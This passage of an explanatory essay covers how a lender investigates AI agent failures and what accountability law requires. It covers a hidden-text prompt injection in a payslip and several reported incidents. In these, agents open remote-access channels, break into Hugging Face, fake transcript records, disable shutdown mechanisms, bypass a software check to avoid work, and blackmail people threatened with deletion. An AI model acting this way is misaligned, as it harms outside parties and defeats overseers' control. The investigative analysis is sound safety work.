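The lender cannot rely on its supplier to keep these records. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic stored customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and had agreed with some approved customers to store nothing. A borrower may not miss a payment until months after applying, when the lender's own copy could be the only one left.

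Microsoft points out that minimal logging and anonymised inputs protect users' privacy but leave investigators with less evidence, and advises organisations to settle this conflict before an incident. Payslips and bank statements are sensitive, so the lender should decide in advance who can open the records and when to delete them. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting redacted logs in incident reports and keeping fuller ones for investigators who ask.

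EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how much outsiders can miss without such records. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data, and Microsoft fixed the flaw after they reported it. The public advisories describe the attack but not why it worked. Ezell and colleagues could not tell whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from its user's requests or had distinguished them and complied anyway, two explanations that would call for different repairs.

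### Listing rival causes

Ezell and colleagues group causes into three types. System factors come from the agent's design and training. Contextual factors come from its task, tools and information. Cognitive errors are failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. The researchers use "cognitive" to describe visible behaviour and don't assume that agents think like people. The payslip loan involves all three types: the software around the agent did not remove white text, the file contained a malicious instruction, and the agent treated that instruction as part of its task.

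The framework therefore helps investigators find contributing causes but does not sort incidents into errors and attacks. Its list of training-data problems, for instance, includes both deliberate poisoning and data that are false by accident. Investigators still have to ask whether somebody intended each cause they find.

Each possible cause of the false income should leave different traces. If the agent misread an unusual layout, it should make the same mistake on genuine payslips with that layout. A faulty update would produce a cluster of wrong incomes starting on one date, and a clerk's mistake would appear in the log under the clerk's name.

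An investigation can go wrong if the list of possible causes leaves out the real one. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how this happened to researchers at Alibaba while they were training an AI agent called ROME. The company's cloud firewall reported a burst of violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team treated it as a conventional security incident and suspected either misconfigured network controls or an outside intruder.

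The violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. The researchers compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. They also found in the logs that the agent had started the actions that led to the traffic. In one case, it had opened a remote-access channel to an outside address, although no task required this.

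The researchers reclassified the suspected security incident as their own agent's behaviour. The matching timestamps and logs are good evidence of where the traffic came from, but the account includes no episode count and no mention of a replay test. Why an agent would act this way is a separate question from what caused the alerts.

Sometimes another organisation holds the missing evidence. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, reported an intrusion by an autonomous agent system in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* says the company did not yet know which model powered the agents. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) recounts that on 20 July OpenAI connected the intrusion with suspicious activity inside its own systems, where its agents were undergoing a security evaluation,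 and disclosed its involvement the next day.

### A replay test on the payslip

The hidden text is an obvious possible cause, but the agent might have ignored it and misread the income for another reason. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that nobody can distinguish a cause from a coincidence just by reading the record of a finished run. Investigators have to change the suspected cause and run the agent again.

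A lender can ask another language model to read the record and suggest causes, but the suggestions are unreliable, so the lender still has to test them. Shah notes that on one 2025 benchmark, the best method identified the step that caused a failure only about 14% of the time. Higher scores can also mislead, because *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a finding that always blaming the last step would be correct in 67–96% of cases on existing benchmarks. *ReplayRCA* also had 13 recent models read records of 62 failed runs and propose one corrected action for each, then tried out the corrections. The best model's corrections raised the success rate by 51 percentage points, but there were five runs that no model could repair.

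For the payslip loan, investigators restore the versions of the agent and scoring model that handled the application. They disconnect email and other live tools so that the test cannot affect real customers. Then they process the original file 20 times and a copy without the hidden text 20 times.

| File | Approved | Refused | Approval rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the hidden text | 18 | 2 | 90% | 70–97% |
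| Without the hidden text | 1 | 19 | 5% | 1–24% |

The effect of the text is

effect = P(approval with text) − P(approval without text) = 90% − 5% = 85 percentage points.

Twenty runs give only a rough estimate of each rate, but the two ranges are far apart. If the text made no difference, a split this uneven would occur less than once in ten million tests. The text almost certainly caused the original approval, though the file might have been approved anyway. If the text never prevents an approval, about 94% of the approvals given when it was present depended on it ((90 − 5) ÷ 90).

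The 20 runs on the unaltered file are essential. Canale and Soulis make a similar comparison in their benchmark by letting the agent repeat its original action, because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second try without any correction. Other results would have led the lender's investigators to different conclusions:

| Approved with text | Approved without text | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
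| 18 of 20 | 17 of 20 | Somebody may have attempted an attack, but something else caused the approval |
| 2 of 20 | 1 of 20 | The original approval was a rare output, or the test did not restore the original conditions |

Removing the text also shortens the file, which might affect the agent. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend a placebo of the same length for such cases. The investigators could replace the instruction with a sentence in white text about office opening hours. If approvals stayed near 1 in 20, the instruction's content must have caused the difference. They could also add the instruction to an honest applicant's payslip to see whether it works there.

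Restoring the original conditions can be hard because the saved files may omit something that affects the outcome. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a simulated environment at 24 points and restored five copies of each, with tools that failed at random 5% or 20% of the time. The copies always agreed with one another but differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points with the lower failure rate, and at 20 with the higher one. The saved files had omitted the position of the random-number generator, and restoring it removed the differences.

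That experiment used no language model, and the differences never changed the final grade, so it does not show how often a real replay would mislead. But it does show that copies can match one another and still be wrong, so the lender should also compare its replays with the original decision record. If the AI company has withdrawn the old version of its model, a test on the new one can only show how the new version treats the payslip.

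The nurse's case needs much less work. The lender can change her credit history from eleven months to three years and recalculate her score once. If she then passes the cut-off, the short history caused her refusal.

### When two causes work together

The payslip loan was also approved because nobody compared the stated income with the bank statements. Suppose the investigators repeat the test with the hidden text in place but add an automatic comparison, and the approvals stop. Either removing the text or adding the check would have prevented the loan, so the hidden text and the missing check each seem responsible for the whole loss.

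Shah handles such cases with the Shapley value, which averages how much each cause adds over every order in which the causes could be introduced. If the hidden text (A) and the missing check (B) do damage only together, A adds nothing when it comes first and the whole loss when it comes second:

share of A = ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½.

By the same calculation, B also gets half. In a simulation where two of three steps jointly caused a failure, Shah's method gave them shares of 0.44 and 0.45 and gave the third almost nothing. The method has passed only simulated tests of this kind, where the answer is known in advance.

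The planted text and the missing check contributed equally to the loss, so "attack" alone is an incomplete finding, and the lender also has a process to repair. The blame need not be equal, because somebody planted the text deliberately, while the missing check may have been an oversight.

### Where the text came from

The replay test shows what the text did, but not who wrote it or why. The borrower is the obvious suspect, but a broker who earns commission on each loan could have prepared the file, or a thief could have applied in the borrower's name. Investigators should ask the employer for its copy of the payslip, check the uploaded file's editing history, and find out which account sent the file and who received the money. If twelve applications contain the same hidden sentence and all came through one broker, that broker becomes the main suspect.

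CoSAI suggests that investigators also consider whether an attack was targeted or opportunistic, and compare it with what others know about current threats. A sentence that works against many lenders' systems may be circulating among people who have never heard of this lender.

Software can help when an agent has read hundreds of documents. *TracLLM* (2025) and *AttnTrace* (2025) describe methods for tracing a wrong answer back to the passages that produced it. *PromptLocate* (2025) describes an experiment with instructions planted in product reviews to make a language model summarise them as "poor quality". An investigator who located the contaminated reviews could identify the users who had posted them. The lender's agent reads only a few documents for each application, so staff could find the text by hand.

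Such methods can lead investigators to an account, but its owner may be a victim of identity theft. CoSAI warns that the tools may also be open to attack. If the lender asked a language model to examine the payslip, the model might follow the instruction it was supposed to find. The lender should run any such tool in isolation, with no access to email or customer files.

### How many alarms are real

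Many investigations will begin with an automatic alarm. Suppose the lender has collected 1,000 wrong decisions, 20 caused by attacks and 980 by errors. A detector flags 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 5% of the errors.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Error | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 alarms, or 27%, are real. The detector is fairly accurate, but errors outnumber attacks 49 to one, so even a small share of them produces most of the alarms. The general formula is

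P(attack | alarm) = d × a ÷ [d × a + f × (1 − a)],

where a is the share of wrong decisions caused by attacks, d is the share of attacks that the detector catches, and f is the share of errors that it wrongly flags. With the same detector, if attacks caused 200 of the 1,000 wrong decisions, 82% of the alarms would be real. An alarm therefore means more during a known wave of fraud than in a quiet month.

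If staff treated all 67 alarms as fraud, they would wrongly blame attackers for 49 errors, and if they ignored the alarms, they would miss 18 attacks. Investigating every alarm at $200 a file would cost $13,400. The lender would lose $15,000 if just five of the attackers succeeded again, at $3,000 a default.

A second, independent piece of evidence can make it much easier to tell attacks from errors. Suppose the uploaded payslip differs from the employer's copy in 80% of attacks but only 2% of errors, where the employer may have reissued it. Among the 67 alarms, investigators would expect a mismatch in about 14 attacks and one error, so about 94% of the files with both an alarm and a mismatch would be attacks. The mismatch would help less if an innocent cause, such as an unusual payslip design, could produce both signs.

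In Microsoft's playbook for investigators, an automatic flag for a jailbreak (an attempt to get round a model's restrictions) counts as a possible sign of attack, not a confirmed one, according to TechInformed's *Microsoft playbook makes AI incident response a telemetry problem*. More than 50 Copilot events from one user in an hour are also worth checking, but a heavy user or an automated process could produce them.

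Investigators looking for a pattern in past attacks also need to consider base rates. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that 85% of the successful attacks in one collection of tests had reached the agent through responses from online services. The same share of the classified test scenarios used that route, so the figure did not show that the route was more dangerous than others. If most attacks on the lender came through payslips, the lender should check what share of all uploads are payslips before concluding that they are riskier than other documents.

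### Stating a confidence level

A report that says only "attack confirmed" combines several claims with different support. Before anyone has interviewed the borrower, the investigators might write:

| Claim | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded income was false | The employer's records | Very high |
| The hidden text caused the approval | The replay test | High |
| Somebody wrote the text to deceive the software | Its wording, the white lettering and the employer's clean copy | High |
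| The borrower was responsible | His account sent the file and he received the money | Moderate, because a broker may have prepared the file |

Failing to find a cause should not clear anyone. *HANSARD* (2026) describes a design for tracing harm in systems of several AI agents, in which investigators declare how far they will search. A null result then means only that they found no cause within that limit, "never exoneration". In the shopkeeper's case, the lender cannot run a replay test because it did not keep his figures and the software firm has since updated the model. The refusal should therefore be classified as "undetermined".

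The lender should be just as cautious about its repairs. Microsoft recommends monitoring the system for a period after each fix and testing it under varied conditions, because one successful test proves little about a model whose answers vary. If the lender removes hidden text from uploads and the agent then rejects the doctored payslip 20 times in a row, the trick could still work up to about 14% of the time. If forgers changed the wording, the lender would have to test the repair again.

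## When an AI agent exceeds its instructions without an attacker

Suppose a payslip is missing from a loan application, and the lender's agent is meant to email the applicant and ask for it. The applicant has also uploaded a message from her employer's payroll office that contains a password. Instead of emailing her, the agent uses the password to log in to the payroll system, downloads the payslip and records her income correctly.

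Nobody planted the password, so the lender has not suffered an attack. "Model error" is also an awkward description, because the agent did a fairly difficult task well and got the right figure. But the employer would find that an outsider had accessed its payroll records, and would reasonably call that a break-in.

### Four explanations

The agent's instructions may have been ambiguous. If the lender told it to "obtain any missing documents", logging in to the payroll system was one way to do so. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post by researchers who investigate why models misbehave, describes a real example. Some models working on maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, even when told not to. The models had two conflicting instructions, and the behaviour, which had looked like self-preservation, disappeared once researchers made clear that the instruction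 about shutdown took priority.

The environment may have been misconfigured. Perhaps the email tool had stopped working that morning, or somebody had given the agent web access it didn't need.

A third possibility is a badly specified goal. If the lender had trained the agent by rewarding it for complete files, however it completed them, logging in would have earned the reward. OpenAI found a similar case in its training runs. An agent had to recreate software without seeing the original, but it got into where the original was stored and copied it. The copy earned a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely.

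Finally, the agent may have a goal that conflicts with its operator's, which Google DeepMind's list of risks calls misalignment. Such an agent would keep using other people's passwords after the lender had forbidden this and repaired the email tool.

The lender could test these explanations by changing one thing at a time on a copy of the agent.

| Explanation | Change to try | Result that would support it |
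|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous instructions | State that only the applicant may supply documents | The agent stops logging in |
| Misconfigured environment | Repair the email tool | The agent emails the applicant |
| Badly specified goal | Retrain it without rewards for documents obtained improperly | Logins become rarer |
| Goal at odds with the lender's | Give clear instructions and working tools, and vary whether anyone is checking | The agent logs in anyway, perhaps more often when nobody is checking |

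The explanations can also combine, because a badly specified goal in training can later produce a misaligned agent. An agent that has been rewarded thousands of times for complete files may come to pursue them whatever the lender tells it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. Each task asks an agent to use one particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string of characters. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and without open access to the internet. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 supplies most of this chronology:

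| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Agents in training look for files that they need but cannot reach, and some leave notes for one another in a shared internal software store |
| Late May | An internal team notices the notes and some forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run gain administrator access to the software store |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to the test and advise that the test need not stop |
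| 4–7 July | The agents' activity causes an outage; OpenAI finds the compromise, makes repairs and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and reach the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems, until Hugging Face shuts them out |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the intrusion, and it informs Hugging Face |

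Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier events as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some of them could have triggered an earlier response. The alert of 27 June is the most instructive, because staff correctly traced it to the company's own test. Knowing this may have made the activity seem less urgent than if it had come from an outsider.

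OpenAI also invited two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents that used the message board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

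### What the agents were after

The investigation by Wijk and colleagues contradicts Fortune's (2026) report in July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". It also revises Fortune's account of the motive, which was that the AI was looking for answers to the test.

The agents often noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. After acknowledging this, one agent wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents held back, and one declined to take part. When another asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request access to a data set, an agent vetoed this as social engineering, although agents on the same board were breaking into a company. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered in their reasoning whether to alert a human, but none that did so.

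Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents' main motive was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60, and finding solutions or records for about 30. OpenAI's report emphasises the search for solutions more, but the two accounts are compatible because many agents had both motives.

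Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answers to their tasks. However, a published paper about ExploitGym had led them to expect that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way, so they broke into another company to look for ways around that check. OpenAI had not installed the check, and the agents could have submitted the answers and passed.

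The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of them. It made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The investigators had no time to check the classification of motives in detail. But a reader sympathetic to the agent would be more likely to play down evidence of knowing misconduct than to invent it, so the finding that agents recognised the limits of their task seems more reliable than the percentages.

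OpenAI attributes the behaviour to an unlucky combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages from other agents. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents with more room to reason were also more likely to join the board, and training had rewarded some earlier probing of off-limits systems.

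The agents had been told to use only the specified flaw, so ambiguous instructions explain little of this behaviour. A fault in the environment (the broken tasks) and a badly specified goal (the rewards in training) together produced agents that knowingly went beyond what their operator wanted. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

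### Cause and response

Hugging Face suffered an attack in the ordinary computer security sense. Intruders entered its production systems without permission, and it had to shut them out and change its credentials whether they were people or AI agents. For OpenAI, the event was a failure of its own system, because no outsider had tampered with its agents. OpenAI was also accountable for the failure, since it had built the agents, switched off their safeguards and restarted the tests on 7 July. Each company could give a correct description from its own position, and a shared incident database would need to record both.

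An incident in Australia shows why the response should be judged separately. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August, notified the Australian government on 10 September and admitted it at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October.

Twelve weeks passed between the access and the notice. OpenAI did not discover what had happened until August, so the delay up to then reflects weak monitoring. It then waited another 10 to 40 days, depending on the exact date of the discovery. Neither a harmless cause, such as a wrong setting, nor a misaligned agent would justify that wait. After the Hugging Face break-in, by contrast, OpenAI informed the victim on the day it made the connection, although Hugging Face had already discovered the intrusion.

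Anthropic gave a different explanation for a similar problem. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Misconfiguration can explain how the tests reached real organisations, but it does not establish whether the models' reasoning identified the targets as real, or whether the models would have stopped if it had. Correcting the settings would be enough if all the evidence available to the models indicated a simulation, but their training would also need attention if they continued after encountering evidence that the targets were real.

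### Telling confusion from misalignment

Investigators have begun to develop methods for finding out why a model took a bad action. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 paper, starts from the problem that the action alone cannot show this. The accompanying post, *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, calls this work model forensics. It defines a bad action as misalignment if the system knew the action violated the user's intent and took it anyway, and as a mistake if the system did not realise it was causing harm.

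In model forensics, investigators first read the model's reasoning text to form hypotheses about its behaviour, then change the instructions or the surroundings to see whether each hypothesis predicts what happens next. They are looking for a general tendency that would explain the result, not only the input that caused it, which an ordinary replay test can identify. Because there is no known correct answer about a model's motives to check against, the researchers look for several independent experiments that support the same explanation. They practised the method in six simulated work environments.

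In one experiment, Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, had to add an automatic check to some software and save its work, but existing faults in the code made the check block the save. In 13% of runs, the model broke its instructions and bypassed the check without repairing the faults. Its reasoning text often mentioned how much work the repairs would be.

The model took the shortcut less often when there were fewer faults to repair, as expected if it was avoiding effort. It never advised somebody else to leave the faults alone, which it should sometimes have done if it had misunderstood the task. The researchers concluded that the model had a real tendency to choose actions that took less effort.

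The researchers then tested whether the model knew that its user would disapprove. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, expecting that a model that knew would choose a narrow review more often after cheating. It did not, but this is only weak evidence that it was unaware, because it may have recognised the test, misunderstood the choice or been unwilling to go as far as a cover-up. The researchers accept that they could easily be wrong.

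Other results also favour ordinary explanations, though some leave part of the behaviour unexplained. The post lists ten worrying cases that investigators traced to apparently benign causes. In one, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people in 86% of runs when they threatened to delete it. Removing a sentence that told the model to consider its ability to pursue its goals reduced the rate to 18%.

The label "benign" can also be too generous. One of the ten explanations is that Claude Mythos Preview acted too aggressively because it was so eager to finish its users' tasks. OpenAI's agents were also trying to finish their tasks. Wanting to finish a task involves no ill will, but it can still lead an agent to break into a company. Under the post's own definition, the agents that recognised the break-in as out of bounds were misaligned.

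Wijk and colleagues could not run experiments of this kind on the main research model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. That was a sensible way to contain the model, but it kept outsiders from testing why the model had acted as it did. Their inquiry's scope did not include how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder, METR wants future inquiries to cover this, as well as whether an agent would have gone further in other circumstances. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

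### Malfunction or adversary

One response is to treat such conduct as a malfunction to be found and repaired. OpenAI's experiments give this approach some support. When OpenAI gave models the standing instructions and surrounding software from its products, their tendency to compromise systems during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold. The figure is preliminary, and because OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, it does not show which mattered more. The drop still fits a malfunction better than an attack, because better instructions would be unlikely to stop a hostile intruder.

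People who hold this view also worry about reading human motives into software. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* notes that one part of a model may produce an action while another part represents it as wrong, so it is hard to attribute a single intention to the model. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that many alarming examples come from staged stress tests and do not mean that models in everyday use have malicious objectives. The Hugging Face break-in also happened during a test, but it affected a real company.

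A company can instead plan for the agent as if it were an adversary, even without believing that it is hostile, because a threat model can describe what the agent is able to do whatever its motives. In July, agents searched for weaknesses in their surroundings, shared what they found and kept trying after a control had stopped them. Making such behaviour rarer may not be enough. With a hundredfold reduction, seven of the 700 agents that joined the attack would still have taken part, and one agent's discovery had been enough to draw in hundreds.

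The agents also tampered with evidence. Wijk and colleagues found faked records of actions in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined, although every case they saw was a small experiment. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, because Wijk and colleagues describe false outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Either way, an organisation that treats its agent only as a faulty machine might trust a log that the agent can alter.

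Unlike human criminals, though, the agents stated their plans openly in their reasoning text and seldom tried to hide from people, since they aimed their deceptions mostly at the automatic scorer. Software that read the reasoning could have caught much of what they did. OpenAI reports that a second model, which it already offers to customers for reviewing risky actions, would have flagged most of the dangerous steps in the runs it tested. This advantage may not last if future models reason in a form that people cannot read.

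The two positions lead to different controls. Treating the conduct as a malfunction leads to clearer instructions, tests that check whether every task is possible, training that stops rewarding forbidden shortcuts, and an acceptable way for an agent to report that it is stuck. Planning for an adversary adds strict limits on what the agent can reach, several independent barriers, records the agent cannot change, and a quick way to shut it down. OpenAI adopted measures of both kinds after July. Its new research environment is designed on the assumption that any single component may be compromised, and the company is extending its monitoring of reasoning text to training and testing.

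When the cause is uncertain, there is good reason to start with controls designed for an adversary. Blocking a forbidden action until a user approves it may be enough for a confused agent, but one that is deliberately evading oversight will look for another way to do the same thing. Strong isolation works in both cases, though it makes the agent slower and less useful. Isolation doesn't remove whatever led the agent to attempt the action, so the organisation still has to find and fix it.

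In the payroll login case, the lender could start by blocking the agent from all outside websites and keeping its activity log on a separate system. It could then rewrite the instruction about missing documents, repair the email tool and let the agent mark a file as incomplete without counting that as a failure. If copies of the agent still tried to log in after these changes, the lender should stop using it on real applications until someone could explain why.

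## The duty to explain a decision and correct it

Nobody can establish why the lender refused the shopkeeper, because it did not keep the figures behind his score. He can still demand an answer, and an ombudsman or a court can decide whether the answer is good enough. The lender would also owe answers to the nurse and to the employer whose payroll records the lender's agent opened without permission.

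### Bovens's account at the lender

In Bovens's scheme, an actor answers to a forum. Each element of that relationship can fail separately.

| Element | At the lender | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The lender | It tells the applicant to ask the software firm |
| Forum | An ombudsman, a court or a bank supervisor | Complaints go only to the head of lending, who set the cut-off |
| Explanation and justification | The reasons for a refusal, and why they are good reasons | The letter mentions only a low score |
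| Questions | The ombudsman asks for the figures behind the score | The lender has not kept them |
| Judgement | The ombudsman finds the refusal right or wrong | The software firm withholds details of the model as a trade secret |
| Consequences | The lender reverses the refusal | It apologises and changes nothing |

The nurse can question the lender, but she cannot make it do anything. The lender has reason to take her questions seriously mainly because an ombudsman or a court might ask them too.

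Elsewhere, Bovens notes that the actor can be an individual or an agency. A loan officer may have to answer to her manager while the lender answers to a court. If the lender disciplined the officer who missed the borrower's false income, it would still have to explain why it had no step for checking that income against his bank statements.

*An Interactionist View of Accountability* describes accountability as a series of steps, mainly after the event, in which the actor first gives reasons and a debate may follow. The debate matters because the first answer is often incomplete. The lender might tell an ombudsman that the nurse's credit history was too short, and the ombudsman might then ask how many borrowers like her the model had learned from.

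### Explaining a score and justifying a refusal

Suppose the scoring model adds up points for five factors, and an applicant needs 100 to pass.

| Factor | Nurse | Average of applicants just above the cut-off | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 4 | 22 | 25 |
| Number of credit accounts | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Repayment record | 28 | 27 | 29 |
| Income | 26 | 21 | 33 |
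| Existing debts | 20 | 17 | 18 |
| Total | 88 | 102 | 120 |

These figures explain how the model arrived at a refusal. The nurse was 12 points short, and her credit history lost her more points than anything else. To justify the refusal, the lender would also have to show that a short history is good evidence about someone with a steady salary and no debts. This would be difficult if most of the short histories in the training data belonged to students with irregular incomes.

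A decision can also be easy to justify even when the model is hard to explain. If an applicant's bank statements showed that he had lost his job and had no other income, a loan officer could defend a refusal without knowing how the model had weighted its inputs.

The same distinction applies after an attack. The fact that the agent obeyed hidden text explains the payslip loan, but it does not justify letting an agent's unchecked figures decide who gets a loan.

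### What an applicant can demand in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect a person, such as an automatic refusal of credit. A lender may still automate such decisions if a contract requires it or the applicant has explicitly consented. In those cases, the applicant can contest the decision, give her point of view and demand that a person intervene. She is also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

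In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what that phrase requires. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, whom the Court calls CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. When she asked how the agency had reached this result, it gave her a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. According to the Vienna court hearing her case, this information showed that she had very good credit standing, which contradicted the assessment the phone company had relied on.

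An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK needed the mathematical formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check these, the agency would also have to supply a list of scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The Court of Justice held instead that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, nor would a detailed account of every step. The Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the actual assessment differed from the one the agency had described to her, the agency also had to explain the difference.

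Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrets protected it from saying more. The Court held that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. Austria could not keep a general rule that denied applicants access whenever a trade secret was involved.

The ruling gives applicants a firm right to understand a decision but a weaker right to verify the explanation, because an official with access to the secret material may check it in their place. It also came more than five years after an Austrian court found, in October 2019, that the agency had not explained itself properly, which is longer than most people would pursue a dispute over a €10 contract.

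The nurse could use the ruling to ask the lender what would have changed her result. The software firm's trade secrets would not excuse a refusal, so the lender needs a contract that requires the firm to give the details to a regulator or court.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to ask the deployer for a clear explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. It covers high-risk systems, which include those that assess an individual's creditworthiness. The decision need not be fully automated, so a refusal by a loan officer who relied on such a system's score could also qualify. The Act's credit-scoring category excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. If one of these systems wrongly flagged an honest applicant's payslip, the applicant might therefore have no right to an explanation under Article 86.

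Article 86 of the Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules for uses such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those rules but depends on their definition of high risk, so applicants probably cannot rely on it before December 2027.

### Reasons for a refusal in the United States

US rules are narrower but more specific. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, gives a lender 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires a written refusal to give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Citing only the lender's internal standards or a failed score is not enough.

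The official commentary, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored. The lender cannot leave out any principal reason, although the commentary says that listing more than four is unlikely to help. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of credit history" would be enough for the nurse, even if she could not see how it related to her ability to repay. Regulation B therefore entitles her to the reasons without a justification for them, and the section on notices gives her no right to have a person review her application again.

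The commentary suggests that the lender choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either for people who only just passed or for all applicants. By the first method, the nurse's two main reasons would be the length of her credit history (18 points below) and her number of credit accounts (5 points below). By the second, they would be the length of her credit history (21 points below) and her income (7 points below). Both methods are acceptable, but the first would encourage her to open another account and the second to look for a better-paid job.

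If the lender sends borderline cases to loan officers, the reasons it gives for refusing them must come from both the score and the officer's assessment. The shopkeeper has nearly the same rights as a consumer if he applied for a business loan and his shop took in no more than $1 million the year before. For either kind of loan, the lender cannot accurately describe factors that it did not record.

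In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew two circulars on these duties, which its *Withdrawn Guidance* lists among many others. One, from 2022, dealt with complex algorithms. The other warned lenders against relying on the checklist of reasons in the CFPB's sample forms, as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials* (2023) explained. The underlying rule remains. A copy of the official text on CustomsMobile, last checked for updates in August 2026, still states that a lender does not comply by ticking the closest reason on a form if that reason is not the one it used.

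Regulation B changed in another way on 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three amendments, none of them to the rule on reasons. One removes the "effects test", under which a practice could count as discrimination because it harmed one group more than others, whatever the lender intended. If the nurse belonged to an ethnic group in which short credit histories were common, her refusal letter might reveal why the lender refused that group more often, but she could no longer challenge the pattern under Regulation B. Advocacy groups have sued to overturn the change, according to National Law Review's *ECOA's Safe Harbor*, so it may not last.

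The campaign group Better Markets says the bank examiners' framework of November 2026 ignores fair-lending risks when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons, NJTODAY.NEWS reported in *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

Colorado goes further than the federal rule. From 1 January 2027, banks there must show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan and let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* adds that customers can request a meaningful human review, to the extent commercially reasonable. A company that refuses a review because of its cost needs specific evidence. A federal court order temporarily restricts enforcement of the law.

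The lender would find it hard to argue that reviews cost too much. If 5% of the 2,200 applicants it refuses each month asked for a review, and each review took an hour, the work would take 110 hours a month, less than one full-time officer could do.

### Two refusal notices

A notice like this would fail:

> After careful consideration by our advanced AI system, we are unable to approve your application. You did not reach the score required by our lending policy. This decision is final.

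Regulation B accepts neither the score nor the policy as a reason. The nurse could not tell from the letter whether the lender had made a mistake, or what she might change before applying again.

A more useful notice might be:

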